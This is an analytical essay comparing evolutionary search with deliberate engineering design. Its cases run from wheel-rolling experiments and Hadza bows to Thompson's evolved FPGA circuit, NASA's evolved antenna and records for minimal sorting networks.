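In *The Evolution of Technology* (1988), the historian George Basalla argued that new artefacts always descend from earlier ones. Eli Whitney's cotton gin had a predecessor in the roller gins of India, and barbed wire resembled the thorny hedges that American farmers already used as fences.

Basalla's examples are good evidence against the idea that inventors start from nothing. They are much weaker evidence about how inventors choose their next step, because an engineer who deliberately improves older machines also produces a series of related designs.

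The economist Brian Arthur, in his 2009 book *The Nature of Technology*, argued that people make new technologies by combining existing ones. He also thought that every technology uses some natural effect. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* illustrates this with the spear-thrower and the bow. Both use leverage, but a bow also stores energy in bent wood. It's hard to see how anyone could get from a spear-thrower to a bow by adjusting the spear-thrower's length or weight.

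Arthur said much the same about the jet engine. Its inventors started from a different principle instead of making small changes to a piston engine, and then found compressors, burners and turbines to carry it out. He thought variation and selection mattered mostly for refining a technology that already existed. He agreed with Campbell that technology evolves, but credited the biggest steps to people who saw that some effect could serve a purpose.

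### Northrop's fixed wheels

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, applied Campbell's ideas to aircraft in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. He stressed that engineers do much of their selecting indirectly, using calculations and wind-tunnel tests in place of flights, so they can reject a bad wing without risking a pilot's life. His 1994 study, *The Retractable Airplane Landing Gear and the Northrop "Anomaly"*, examines a design choice that looks puzzling in hindsight.

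Around 1930 most aeroplanes flew with their wheels exposed to the airstream. A designer who wanted more speed could enclose the wheels and struts in streamlined casings, called trousers, or fold the landing gear away in flight. Folding removes most of the drag, but it adds weight, cost and a mechanism that can jam. Boeing's Monomail of 1930 and Lockheed's Orion of 1931 had folding gear. Jack Northrop, who designed some of the fastest American aircraft of the time, kept his wheels fixed and enclosed them in trousers.

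By the end of the 1930s retractable landing gear was normal on fast aeroplanes, and Northrop's company had adopted it too. Vincenti argued that Northrop's earlier choice of a carefully streamlined fixed gear was reasonable at the speeds of the early 1930s, and that designers couldn't foresee how completely retractable gear would replace it.

The physics helps explain why the answer changed. The power needed to overcome the drag of a given part grows roughly with the cube of speed, so an aeroplane flying twice as fast needs about eight times the power to pull the same wheels through the air. The extra weight of a folding mechanism doesn't grow like that. At some speed folding the wheels becomes worthwhile, but in 1930 nobody knew exactly what that speed was for a practical aeroplane, or how soon ordinary aircraft would reach it.

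Vincenti's case is convincing on the limits of foresight, since capable engineers with the same theory chose different designs and experience showed which worked better. It is less convincing as evidence that they searched blindly, because they considered only a handful of landing-gear arrangements and had reasons for each one.

### A wheel and a bow

Historical cases rarely reveal how much the people involved understood. Maxime Derex and three colleagues measured such understanding directly in an experiment published in 2019. They asked 140 young adults in Lille, one at a time, to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track about a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements.

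Two things determine how fast such a wheel goes. It spins up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is above and to the right of the axle. The best wheel is a compromise, because shifting the centre of mass means moving some weight outward.

Half of the participants worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. The average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person in each chain to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154.

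After their attempts, the participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that neither would be. The first people in the chains got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47, while guessing would give about 3.3. Understanding had stayed about the same even though the wheels had improved a great deal.

The other 70 participants could also pass on a short written theory of what makes the wheel go faster, but their wheels improved at a similar rate. Most theories covered only one of the two factors, or neither. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, probably because they tried a narrower range of wheels.

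This is strong evidence that a device can improve without its makers coming to understand it, but it doesn't show that their proposals were blind. Participants favored balanced wheels and wheels with the centre of mass up and to the right, and each chain made only 25 attempts in a space of 20,736 possible arrangements. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of a correct theory, since only six people inherited one that covered both factors. A mechanical engineer could probably have calculated a good arrangement before touching the wheel. Participants also couldn't do what Arthur thought inventors do, because they could change only the positions of four weights.

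Real toolmakers seem to understand more. Jacob Harris and Brian Wood lived for several months with the Hadza, who hunt and gather in northern Tanzania, and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77. They asked how small modifications, such as making the bow harder to pull or setting the string further from the wood, would affect the arrow's speed or the noise of the bow, according to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021).

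They and their colleague Robert Boyd compared the answers with engineering research on bows. The makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and seemed to base some choices on custom rather than performance. Older men knew no more about how bows work than younger ones, though Hadza boys start copying their elders' bow making at about three. Yet Harris calls the bow "an elegant solution to an exceptionally complex optimization problem".

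Interviews may underestimate what these men know. Someone who can't predict in words what a longer gap between string and wood will do might still feel that a bow is badly strung and correct it. The interviews also can't show what people understood thousands of years ago, when they first improved the bow. Still, the two studies make both extreme views look unlikely. Boyd, who worked on both, thinks the bow study supports relying more on accumulated culture than on individual expertise. Harris says the study also found parts of the technology where causal knowledge probably mattered.

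### Are engineers' proposals blind?

Most engineers would object to Campbell because they don't propose designs at random, or even spread their proposals evenly across the possibilities. An engineer who needs a stronger beam makes it deeper because she knows that depth adds stiffness, and she never considers materials that are obviously unsuitable.

Campbell argued that an engineer's knowledge is itself the product of earlier selection. Somebody once tried beams of different shapes, some broke, and people remembered the results. *The Principle of Blind Variation* likewise argues that expectations about what will work come from past successes and failures, and that it should be possible to trace all knowledge back to blind trials at some earlier stage. Campbell added that even a very good shortcut still involves some blind search. People who think before they act are trying out actions in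 their heads, where mistakes do less harm.

This reply may make the theory impossible to refute. Suppose an engineer calculates the dimensions of an unusual bridge and gets them right the first time. Campbell can say that she only applied old knowledge. If she did learn something new, she must have gone beyond what she knew, and he can call that step blind. *Without Miracles* raises this worry about the claim that any step beyond existing knowledge is blind "of necessity", which may be true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried. The book replies that a theory isn't false just because it can be stated as a tautology, and that it may also have a version that evidence could count against.

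Campbell's reply conflates two claims, one of which is about where knowledge came from. That claim is substantive, since it would be false if people were born with useful knowledge that neither their own trials nor their ancestors' had produced. But we can learn almost nothing from it about how engineers work now. A student who learns the formula for a beam doesn't have to repeat the collapses that led to it, and her employer pays only for the trials she still has to make.

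The other claim is that engineers' proposals today are blind. This can be tested by checking whether they succeed more often than chance. As a general claim it is false, since even the people in Lille, who had no real theory, did better than chance. Campbell therefore defends his account of history by giving up most of what the engineers objected to.

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, tries to make the dispute more precise by describing each idea with three quantities: how likely a person was to think of it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. He concludes that creativity is inversely related to "sightedness", the opposite of blindness. This may be partly true by definition, because if an idea counts as creative only when nobody knew it would work, creative ideas have to be fairly blind.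 His quantities are still useful because they make blindness a matter of degree.

### How much knowledge, and where it goes

Prior knowledge runs from ignorance through educated guesses to full expertise in *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021). Simon's division between generating and testing suggests using such a scale twice, once for how much knowledge goes into proposing candidates and once for how much goes into judging them. The cases so far then look like this:

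| Case | Knowledge in proposing | Knowledge in judging |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None about which changes will help | None, since organisms simply live or die |
| Rechenberg's folded plate | People chose the joints, and the changes were random | A measurement of drag |
| Koza's loudspeaker circuit | Random changes and mixing of parents | A simulation based on circuit theory |
| The wheel in Lille | Intuition, plus two earlier wheels | A timed run |
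| Northrop's landing gear | Experience and aerodynamics | Calculations and tests, then years of flying |

Deliberate design usually draws on a lot of knowledge both to propose changes and to judge them, but a search can use much more knowledge for one than for the other. Koza's program made changes blindly and evaluated them with a detailed theory. A language model that writes candidate programs uses a great deal of knowledge to propose them.

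Knowledge built into a test can't always make up for ignorance in the proposals. A test might pass every good design but also one bad design in a hundred. If one in ten of an engineer's proposals is good, then out of 1,000 proposals the test passes 100 good designs and 9 bad ones, so she can mostly trust it. If a blind process produces one good design in a million, the same test passes that one along with about 10,000 bad ones. Evolutionary search does better than pure guessing, but it still tries far more candidates than an engineer does, so it has many more chances to produce a bad design that passes.

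### Knowing why it works

Neither scale measures whether anyone can explain the finished product. An engineer with excellent hunches might propose good designs and recognize them at once, yet be unable to tell a colleague why they work. Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, treats explanation as the main difference between search and design in his 2020 essay *Search versus design*. He defines search as any process that tries many candidates and keeps whatever scores best, including the training of neural networks.

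On his account, designers alternate between putting pieces together, which he calls construction, and reorganizing what they've built into parts that each have a simple and accurate description, which he calls factorization. A carpenter building a shed needs to know that a two-by-four is strong, won't bend and can be cut to any length, but not how the sawmill made it. Similarly, a programmer moves a tangle of code into a function and writes one line about what it does so that she can forget the details.

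Search produces only the construction, because it needs only a score. Flint's example is a neural network that learns to sort lists of whole numbers and passes every test, but there is always a longer list or a larger number that nobody tried. With an ordinary sorting program, a person can check each part and work out why the program must be right for every list.

Designers in Flint's essay still do a lot of trial and error. He warns that software companies sometimes plan all the parts of a system before building any of it, and that they describe those parts wrongly because people learn about their materials by building. This fits Campbell's account very well. But when a test fails, a designer can revise her explanation as well as the code.

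So Flint's distinction holds up even if Campbell was right about where all knowledge comes from. But it depends on the explanations being accurate, and people readily invent inaccurate ones. The usual check is to change something and see whether the explanation predicted the result. The people in Lille got more than half of the answers wrong when Derex's team gave them this kind of test on wheels like the ones they had just improved.

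## Nozzles, circuits and antennas that evolution found

Sometimes engineers have no accurate explanation to start from. In 1968 Hans-Paul Schwefel wanted a nozzle that would accelerate a mixture of hot liquid and vapor, but nobody could reliably calculate how such a mixture would flow. He built the nozzle as a stack of metal rings with conical holes, chose at random which rings to swap, add or remove, and kept the changes that made it more efficient. He started from the usual smooth shape, which narrows to a throat and widens again, and ended up with a much more efficient nozzle with odd bulging chambers along its length.

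Any good machinist could have made that nozzle from a drawing, but in 1968 nobody had a theoretical reason to draw it, and testing every possible stack of rings would have taken far too long. The nozzle is therefore good evidence that selection can reach designs that engineers can't reach with the theory and budget they have at the time, but we can infer little from it about what they could reach with a better theory.

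### Two tones and a hundred cells

Thompson's tone discriminator is the most famous case. The circuit had to tell a signal that repeats 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) from one that repeats 10,000 times a second (10 kHz), holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson admits that this would be trivially easy with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor outside the chip, but he deliberately ruled these out. Many people thought the task was impossible with what remained, which was 100 logic cells that each react within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the signals the circuit had to tell apart.

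The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Eighteen bits per cell determine what the cell computes and what it passes to its four neighbors. A string of 1,800 bits therefore describes a whole circuit, and there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁴², possible strings. None of them can damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

Thompson started with 50 random strings. In each round the program copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others, flipping 2.7 bits per string on average. To score a circuit, his equipment fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones.

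An earlier version of this evaluator checked only whether the output counted as a digital high or low, and those runs failed. Circuits that copied their input to their output also scored slightly above zero because of a quirk in the measurement, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson had to adjust the formula until such circuits scored zero.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 rounds, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By round 1,400, its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, and a little later it produced waveforms that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last unwanted spikes disappeared at around round 4,100, and he stopped the run after 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, with about 250,000 tests at five seconds each, and he worked on something else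 in the meantime.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of them had no connected path to the output. One computed a value that no other cell used, yet the circuit worked much worse when he fixed that value. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic interference.

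He also tested the circuit at other temperatures, heating the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The circuit worked perfectly at every temperature the chip had experienced during evolution. At 43.0 °C and 23.5 °C, both outside that range, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

When Thompson loaded the final population into a different part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7 percent, a smaller drop than people often suppose. Another member of the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more rounds of evolution restored perfect performance.

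### What later tests explained

Further analysis at Sussex showed that whenever the input goes high, all the feedback loops in the circuit settle within about 20 nanoseconds, and then nothing seems to happen until the input falls again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of that fall, the output takes the value that is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended. Some physical property of the chip must therefore change during the pulse.

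The researchers ruled out stray pulses, self-heating and the slow beat that Thompson's earlier simulated circuit had used as explanations. They guessed that a small electric charge builds up or drains away somewhere in the chip, but couldn't confirm it. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. The researchers could explain the role of the unconnected cells, which lie beside the wires that carry the most time-sensitive signals and slightly change how long those signals are delayed. They also found that the circuit resets itself every time the input goes high, so it is unlikely to go wrong after months of normal operation.

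It is hard to see why anyone would have drawn this circuit, since the researchers couldn't fully explain its timing even when they had the finished circuit. But an engineer limited to the same 100 cells might still do the task by joining an odd number of inverters in a ring, which oscillates by itself, and counting the oscillations during each pulse. That would probably take more than 32 cells. Thompson didn't set up a contest with human designers, but he thinks it reasonable to claim that his circuit needs significantly less silicon than a human designer would. He concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

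Unusual circuits can also be useless. In another experiment, Layzell tried to evolve a circuit that would oscillate at a certain frequency. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), the evolved circuit worked as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the measuring equipment. It had no internal feedback loops to produce the signal itself. An engineer wouldn't design such an oscillator, because it stops working when someone moves the computer.

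In 1999 Thompson and colleagues were still cautious, calling it a good working hypothesis that evolution could produce better circuits in practice. They wrote that useful and radically unconventional circuits were "in sight".

By about 2010, researchers were still evolving circuits of roughly the size they had managed fifteen years earlier, and the results seldom competed with ordinary designs. Bigger circuits need longer strings, which usually means many more tests. Xilinx also stopped making the XC6216, and manufacturers generally kept secret what the configuration bits in later chips did, so researchers could no longer let an algorithm set them freely. Enthusiasts have since decoded some small chips, which has made experiments like Thompson's possible again.

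### An antenna for three satellites

NASA's evolved antenna had a practical job. The Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three small satellites, each about half a metre across, that measured how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic field. Each carried one antenna on top and one underneath. Linden, Hornby and colleagues give the original requirements for an antenna:

- transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at 7,209.125 MHz
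- reflect little of the signal back down the feed line, with a standing wave ratio below 1.2 when transmitting and 1.5 when receiving (a ratio of 1 means no reflection)
- have a gain of at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, meaning that the signal there is at least as strong as from an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions
- weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide

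Before the search began, the researchers drew on their experience with wire antennas to choose a design with four identical bent arms, each a quarter turn from the next, so the program had to evolve only one arm. They used two evolutionary algorithms. One described the arm by the coordinates of its bends, and the other, a form of genetic programming, used a construction language. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, compare this language to LOGO, a programming language in which the user steers a drawing "turtle".

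The construction language has four commands. One adds a straight wire of a given length and thickness, and each of the other three turns the direction of building around a different axis. A short program might turn 30 degrees and add a wire 1 cm long. Programs can also branch, which makes the arm branch. The evolved programs had up to a dozen turns in a row where two would have been enough.

A simulator calculated how each antenna would perform, and the program combined the results into a single score, where lower is better:

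F = V × G × O

V rises when the antenna reflects too much of its signal. G is 1 plus a tenth of the shortfall in gain, in decibels, summed over all the sampled directions. The program measured the shortfall from a target of 0.5 decibels, rather than the required 0, to allow for errors in the simulation. O is 1 plus a tenth of the number of sampled directions in which the gain is below about 0 decibels.

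Suppose an antenna has a gain of −0.5 decibels in ten sampled directions and reaches the target everywhere else. It falls 1 decibel short in each of the ten, so G is 2. The gain in all ten is below 0, so O is also 2, and the antenna scores four times as badly as one that reaches the target in every direction. In the runs that used the construction language, the program scored each antenna several times with small random errors in its angles and wire thicknesses, and kept the worst score. This favored antennas that would still work if a technician bent a wire slightly wrong.

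### Redesign within a month

While an evolved four-armed antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 decibels within 40 degrees of its axis, which the four-armed design couldn't provide because its symmetry leaves no signal directly along the axis.

The researchers therefore told the program to evolve an antenna with a single arm. They banned branches, which had been hard to make precisely. Because the satellites spin about 40 times a minute, they also replaced one of the penalties in the score with a penalty for uneven gain. They had a new design and a prototype within a month. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the changes to the algorithms as "minimal" and mostly limited to the score. The code may have needed little change, but someone had to understand why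 a symmetrical antenna would fail. The satellites flew in March 2006 with the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

NASA had also hired a contractor, who used conventional methods to design an antenna with four wires wound into a helix. Linden and colleagues report that, on a model of the satellite, two helices achieved 38 percent efficiency, one helix with one evolved antenna achieved 80 percent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent. But the contractor had designed the helix before the orbit changed, and a helix redesigned for the new orbit might have done better.

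Lohn, Hornby and Linden gave two different accounts of the earlier antennas in their 2004 entry for a prize. In the abstract, they called the evolved antennas "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. Later in the entry, they claimed that the contractor's antenna failed to meet the mission requirements and the evolved one met them.

The difference arose partly because the two designs had different targets, according to the 2003 paper. NASA had issued strict requirements and a list of "desired" values, which included more gain close to the horizon. The contractor aimed for the desired values and missed some of the strict requirements, but the mission's managers accepted the helix anyway. The evolutionary program optimized only for the strict requirements. The two antennas were therefore good at somewhat different things, and it's misleading to say simply that the evolved one was better.

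The researchers estimate that the first evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the helix. The estimate probably leaves out their earlier years of work on evolving wire antennas, and the search used a large NASA computer. Even taken at face value, the estimate shows that engineers could produce an acceptable antenna with a similar amount of work.

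The antenna is better evidence that evolution can find unconventional designs. It is a few centimetres of wire bent like an opened paper clip, and Lohn and colleagues say that expert designers would probably not produce such a structure. But the researchers chose a type of antenna that engineers already knew, and only the exact way the wire bends looked unfamiliar. They also say that they didn't compare their algorithms with any other search method, because they only wanted an antenna that worked.

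### What counts as competing with people

Koza's list of 76 results contains many more cases. He calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight criteria. In *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive (“HUMIE”) Winners*, Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014) counted how many of the 42 winners from 2004 to 2013 of an annual prize for such results met each criterion. The table gives simplified criteria, and a winner could meet several.

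| Criterion | Winners |
|---|---|
| Repeats or improves on a patented invention, or could be patented now | 10 |
| At least equals a result that was accepted as new science when published | 20 |
| At least equals a result in an archive kept by recognized experts | 8 |
| Publishable as new science, however it was produced | 29 |
| At least equals the latest human solution to a long-standing problem | 25 |
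| At least equals something that was considered an achievement when first discovered | 25 |
| Solves a problem of indisputable difficulty | 26 |
| Holds its own in a contest against people or their programs | 9 |

None of these criteria requires a result that people couldn't reach. For example, Koza includes a soccer-playing program that did impressively for an evolved program but finished in the middle of a field of 34 programs written by people.

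Of the 76 results, 31 involve patents. In 29 of those, genetic programming repeated what an earlier patented invention did. Only two produced new patentable inventions, and both concern controllers, the devices that keep a machine or process at a desired setting. One of the repeated inventions is an electrical filter that George Campbell patented in 1917. Evolving it again is a real achievement for a program with no built-in knowledge of filters, but Campbell designed it about eighty years earlier without a computer.

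Koza describes six circuits and six lens systems, each evolved to do the same job as a patented invention. Only one circuit and one lens system infringed the patent. The other ten designs either used the inventor's principle in a different arrangement or solved the problem in another way. He suggests that most specifications have many solutions and that the program isn't biased towards the ones people have thought of. This is good evidence that engineers' habits leave workable designs unexplored. It doesn't show that the unexplored designs are better, since the program stopped once a design met the inventor's specification.

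He also argues that these searches needed surprisingly little expertise. For the lenses, his group used the table of materials, distances and curvatures that optical designers normally write, and no rules of thumb about good lenses. This counts against the claim that people always put the answer into the representation, although the simulator did contain the laws of optics, which people had worked out over centuries.

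A list of successes can't show how often a method fails. Koza listed the results he knew about, and his own group had produced 28 of them by 2002. If researchers reported their best 76 results, the list would look much the same whether they had tried genetic programming on a hundred problems or a thousand. Kannappan and colleagues studied only prizewinners, two of whom had together won eight of the prizes.

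One of those winners is nevertheless strong evidence that evolution can save computation. Spector's team worked on finite algebras, which are small sets of elements with rules for combining them. Mathematicians wanted expressions that use these rules to compute certain useful functions. Searching through all expressions in order of length finds the shortest one, but takes astronomically long except in the simplest cases. A known theorem gives an expression quickly, but it is usually astronomically long. Genetic programming beat every earlier method by several orders of magnitude in either time or length.

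People could in principle have found these expressions with the older methods, given enough time, but they had no practical way to find short ones. The results also led to new mathematical theory, so a successful search can make later problems easier for people to solve by reasoning.

Koza's experience also suggests that the amount of computation matters a great deal. His group's first computer produced none of the group's 28 results. The last computer was about 13,900 times faster than the first, and the two new controller inventions came from 29-day runs on it.

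### Strange designs without evolution

Other kinds of search produce equally odd designs. In 2015 Jelena Vučković's group at Stanford built a device on a silicon chip, less than three thousandths of a millimetre across, that sends two colors of infrared light down separate channels. The task resembles Thompson's, but here software used the equations of electromagnetism to work out how a small change at each point of the device would affect its performance. It then adjusted all the points together and repeated the calculation.

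This is a form of gradient descent, which uses calculus to adjust all the numbers in a system at once in the direction that reduces the error. It involved no population or random mutations. The finished device is an irregular pattern of silicon and gaps that no engineer would have drawn by hand.

In 2025, Mario Krenn and colleagues used software to design gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers and mirrors to measure minute changes in distance. They described a detector as a large grid of possible optical parts with adjustable settings. The software could remove parts by gradually changing these settings, since a mirror that reflects nothing is effectively absent. It improved the designs mainly by gradient descent from many starting points, and the researchers kept the best. Nobody has built any of these detectors yet, but in simulation some were more sensitive than the leading human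 plan for a next-generation detector, and a number of them used arrangements that the researchers found hard to understand.

The radio chips that Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described in 2024 are a less clear comparison. The group trained a neural network to predict how an irregular patch of metal would affect a radio signal, which is much quicker than simulating it. The resulting shapes look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. But the network only predicts how a shape will perform, so something else has to propose the shapes. A genetic algorithm can do that as well as any other search method, so a design that comes from machine learning may still depend partly on evolutionary search.

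The Stanford device and the detectors show that a strange-looking design is not evidence that evolution has special power. In these projects, as in NASA's, people wrote a representation that allowed unfamiliar arrangements and had a computer evaluate the results without regard to how they looked.

Selection does have an advantage when nobody has a good model. Gradient descent requires knowing how a small change in each number will affect the result. Thompson's algorithm had only a string of bits that were either on or off, and a measured voltage. He had no equation for the effect his circuit came to rely on, so calculus couldn't have led anyone to it. Schwefel was in a similar position with his nozzle. NASA's researchers had a good simulator, and an antenna's lengths and angles can vary smoothly, so gradient descent might have worked for at least part of their problem.

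To find out how much selection itself contributes, researchers would have to compare several search methods using the same representation, evaluator and number of trials. If gradient descent or random guessing produced equally good antennas, most of the credit would belong to the people who designed the representation and evaluator.

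## Sorting networks and enzymes, attacked by both routes

Sorting networks allow a fairer comparison than antennas do, because hand designers, evolutionary algorithms and other programs all build them from the same part, the comparator, and every network has to pass the same test. A comparator takes two numbers and puts the smaller on its upper output and the larger on its lower one. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators that sorts any set of numbers. Graphics chips and cryptographic systems use such networks, and engineers generally want as few comparators as possible.

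The smallest network for four numbers has five comparators. It can be drawn as four horizontal wires, numbered 1 to 4 from the top, with a number traveling along each from left to right. The first two comparators join wire 1 to wire 3 and wire 2 to wire 4. The next two join 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, and the last joins 2 to 3. If the numbers arrive as 4, 2, 3, 1, the first two comparators turn them into 3, 1, 4, 2. The next two give 1, 3, 2, 4, and the last gives 1, 2, 3, 4. After the first four comparators the smallest number is always on wire 1 and the largest on wire 4, so only the middle two can still be in the wrong order.

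Sorting networks are easy to test because any network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers, a theorem called the zero-one principle. A network with 16 inputs therefore needs 65,536 tests instead of one for each of the 21 trillion possible orderings. A network that passes all of these tests is correct, and running them requires no model of the physical world.

### Sixteen inputs

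In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method for building sorting networks that needed 65 comparators for 16 inputs, and they conjectured that this was the minimum. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, calls what followed "a long history of successive surprises". Kenneth Batcher found a network with 63 in 1964, as did Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth independently. G. Shapiro found one with 62 in 1969, and later that year M. W. Green designed one by hand with 60. Nobody has found a smaller network since, though the best proof so far rules out only networks with fewer than 57.

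Hillis ran his evolutionary search on populations of 65,536 candidate networks for up to 5,000 generations. The program scored each candidate by the percentage of test lists it sorted correctly, and only the better half could breed. It placed the candidates on a grid and mated them with others nearby. The best network from these runs had 65 comparators, no better than Bose and Nelson's.

He saw two problems. The population settled early on one or a few decent solutions and then usually stopped improving, because any small change made them worse. Most of the testing was also wasted. After a few generations almost every reasonable network passed most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished better networks from worse ones.

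Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as "parasites" on the networks. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists that occupied one place on the grid and scored a point for every list the network there failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exposed it multiplied, the scores of those networks fell, and other kinds of network could spread. The population therefore kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations. Because the surviving tests were the difficult ones, a few were enough to judge each network. The best result had 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

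That is a real improvement, but Hillis doesn't compare the runs at equal computation. The runs with parasites needed less computation per generation and could usefully run for more generations, so some of the gain may have come from the extra generations.

In both kinds of run, Hillis started every candidate with the 32 comparators that begin most of the best networks known, and filled only the remaining places at random. More than half of a 61-comparator network could therefore have come straight from earlier human designs. Kelly's retelling in *Out of Control* omits the fixed start and describes each program as "initially a random sequence of instructions". Hillis also gave every candidate at least 60 comparators, to match Green's record, so the search could have beaten Green only by finding a network in which some comparators did nothing.

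Green's success doesn't prove that hand design was efficient, either. In the seven years before his network, several very capable people had tried and stopped at 65, 63 or 62 comparators. The human result is also the best of many attempts, and nobody counted the failures.

### Who holds the records

In 1995, an evolutionary program by Hugues Juillé found a 13-input network with 45 comparators, one fewer than the best that people had designed. Dobbelaere's *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs* lists the best known networks for up to 32 inputs, many of which came from his evolutionary program, SorterHunter. The program reduced the record for 23 inputs from 118 comparators to 114. It also found a 16-input network with 60 comparators, and Dobbelaere was surprised that its last three layers were identical to those in Green's network.

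A layer is a group of comparators that share no wires and so can work at the same time. Fewer layers make a network faster but sometimes require extra comparators. The best 16-input networks have either 60 comparators in 10 layers or 61 in 9.

The table shows which methods produced the records for each number of inputs. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (Wang, 2025) gives the records for layers, and Dobbelaere's list, as of November 2025, gives most of the others.

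| Method | Fewest comparators | Fewest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand design, including rules for merging smaller networks | 2–12, 14–16, 30–32 | 2–16, 29–32 |
| People working with analysis software | 17 | 18, 21, 22 |
| Evolutionary search | 13, 18–29 | 25, 26 |
| A partial design completed by a logic solver | none | 17, 19, 20, 23, 24, 27, 28 |

Evolution has done best at saving comparators in medium-sized networks. People had already designed very good small networks, and the record networks for the three largest sizes still use Batcher's rule from the 1960s, which sorts two halves of the input separately and then merges them. For 32 inputs, this takes two 60-comparator networks and 65 more comparators to merge their outputs, for a total of 185.

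Batcher's rule works for any number of inputs, while an evolutionary run produces one network for one size. In 1983 Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi described a construction that needs far fewer comparators than Batcher's, but only for numbers of inputs too large to matter in practice. No search could have found this construction by testing individual networks. The two approaches can also be combined, since a better small network, whether evolved or designed, can be used in Batcher's rule to improve larger ones.

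Wang's own record shows how much a designer can gain from knowing the problem. He noticed that only two sizes had a best of 13 layers while six had 14, and this unevenness made him suspect that 14 was too many for 27 and 28 inputs. He assumed that a good 28-input network would look the same upside down, which greatly reduced the number of possibilities. He then stacked strong five-layer openings for 16 and 12 wires and extended them one comparator at a time, keeping the 64 most promising versions at each step. Finally, he used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, to find the last seven layers. The computation took less than 20 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer and produced a network with 13 layers, and removing one wire gave the record for 27 inputs too.

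Keeping the 64 best versions is a kind of selection, so Wang's method isn't purely deliberate design. But he proposed additions systematically, and the solver worked from a logical description of what the finished network had to do. SorterHunter also uses the mirror symmetry, so the two methods differ less in their basic knowledge of sorting networks than in how they use it to finish one.

### What only a proof can settle

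The minimum number of comparators is known for sorting networks with up to 12 inputs. Floyd and Knuth settled the question for up to 8 inputs in the 1960s, and Michael Codish and colleagues settled 9 and 10 about half a century later. Harder (2020), in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, proved that 11 inputs need 35 comparators and 12 inputs need 39. Each proof showed that the smallest network already known was the smallest possible, so evolution could at best equal it. In 1997 Koza and his colleagues evolved a seven-input network of 16 comparators, which used fewer than a design patented in 1962 and matched the best known design.

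Such a proof has to rule out every smaller network. With 9 inputs there are 36 possible pairs of wires, so there are 36²⁴, or about 2 × 10³⁷, ways to list 24 comparators. The programs avoid checking most of these by comparing unfinished networks. Suppose two unfinished networks, A and B, have the same number of comparators, and every list of 0s and 1s that can come out of A can also come out of B. Then any set of comparators that completes B also completes A, so the programs can discard B and every network built from it. If A and B don't meet this condition at first, renumbering the wires often makes them meet it.

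Harder didn't need a separate search for 12 inputs. An older theorem by David Van Voorhis shows that a 12-input network needs at least 4 more comparators than an 11-input one. Since 11 inputs require 35, 12 require at least 39, and a network with 39 was already known. Harder also had his program write out a certificate for the 11-input result, which he checked with a second program he had formally proved correct.

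An evolutionary search can't prove that no smaller network exists. If it fails to find a network with 34 comparators for 11 inputs, the reason may be that there isn't one or that the search got stuck. This matters a great deal for larger networks. For 31 inputs, the best known network has 180 comparators, but the proven lower bound is only 141.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, October 2026) reports an attempt on this case by AI agents, with no human help after the launch. They chose it because the record was just the 32-input network with a wire removed, and nobody had improved it by search. The agents wrote evolutionary programs in the style of SorterHunter that started from the record and moved, swapped, added or deleted comparators at random. One program could evaluate about 300,000 networks a second on each of four processor cores, so in its 48-minute run it would have tried about 3.5 billion.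 Another program came close to a network with 179 comparators, with only one list of 0s and 1s left unsorted. None of the programs found one that sorted every list, so the result was a "tie" only because the agents still had the network they had started with.

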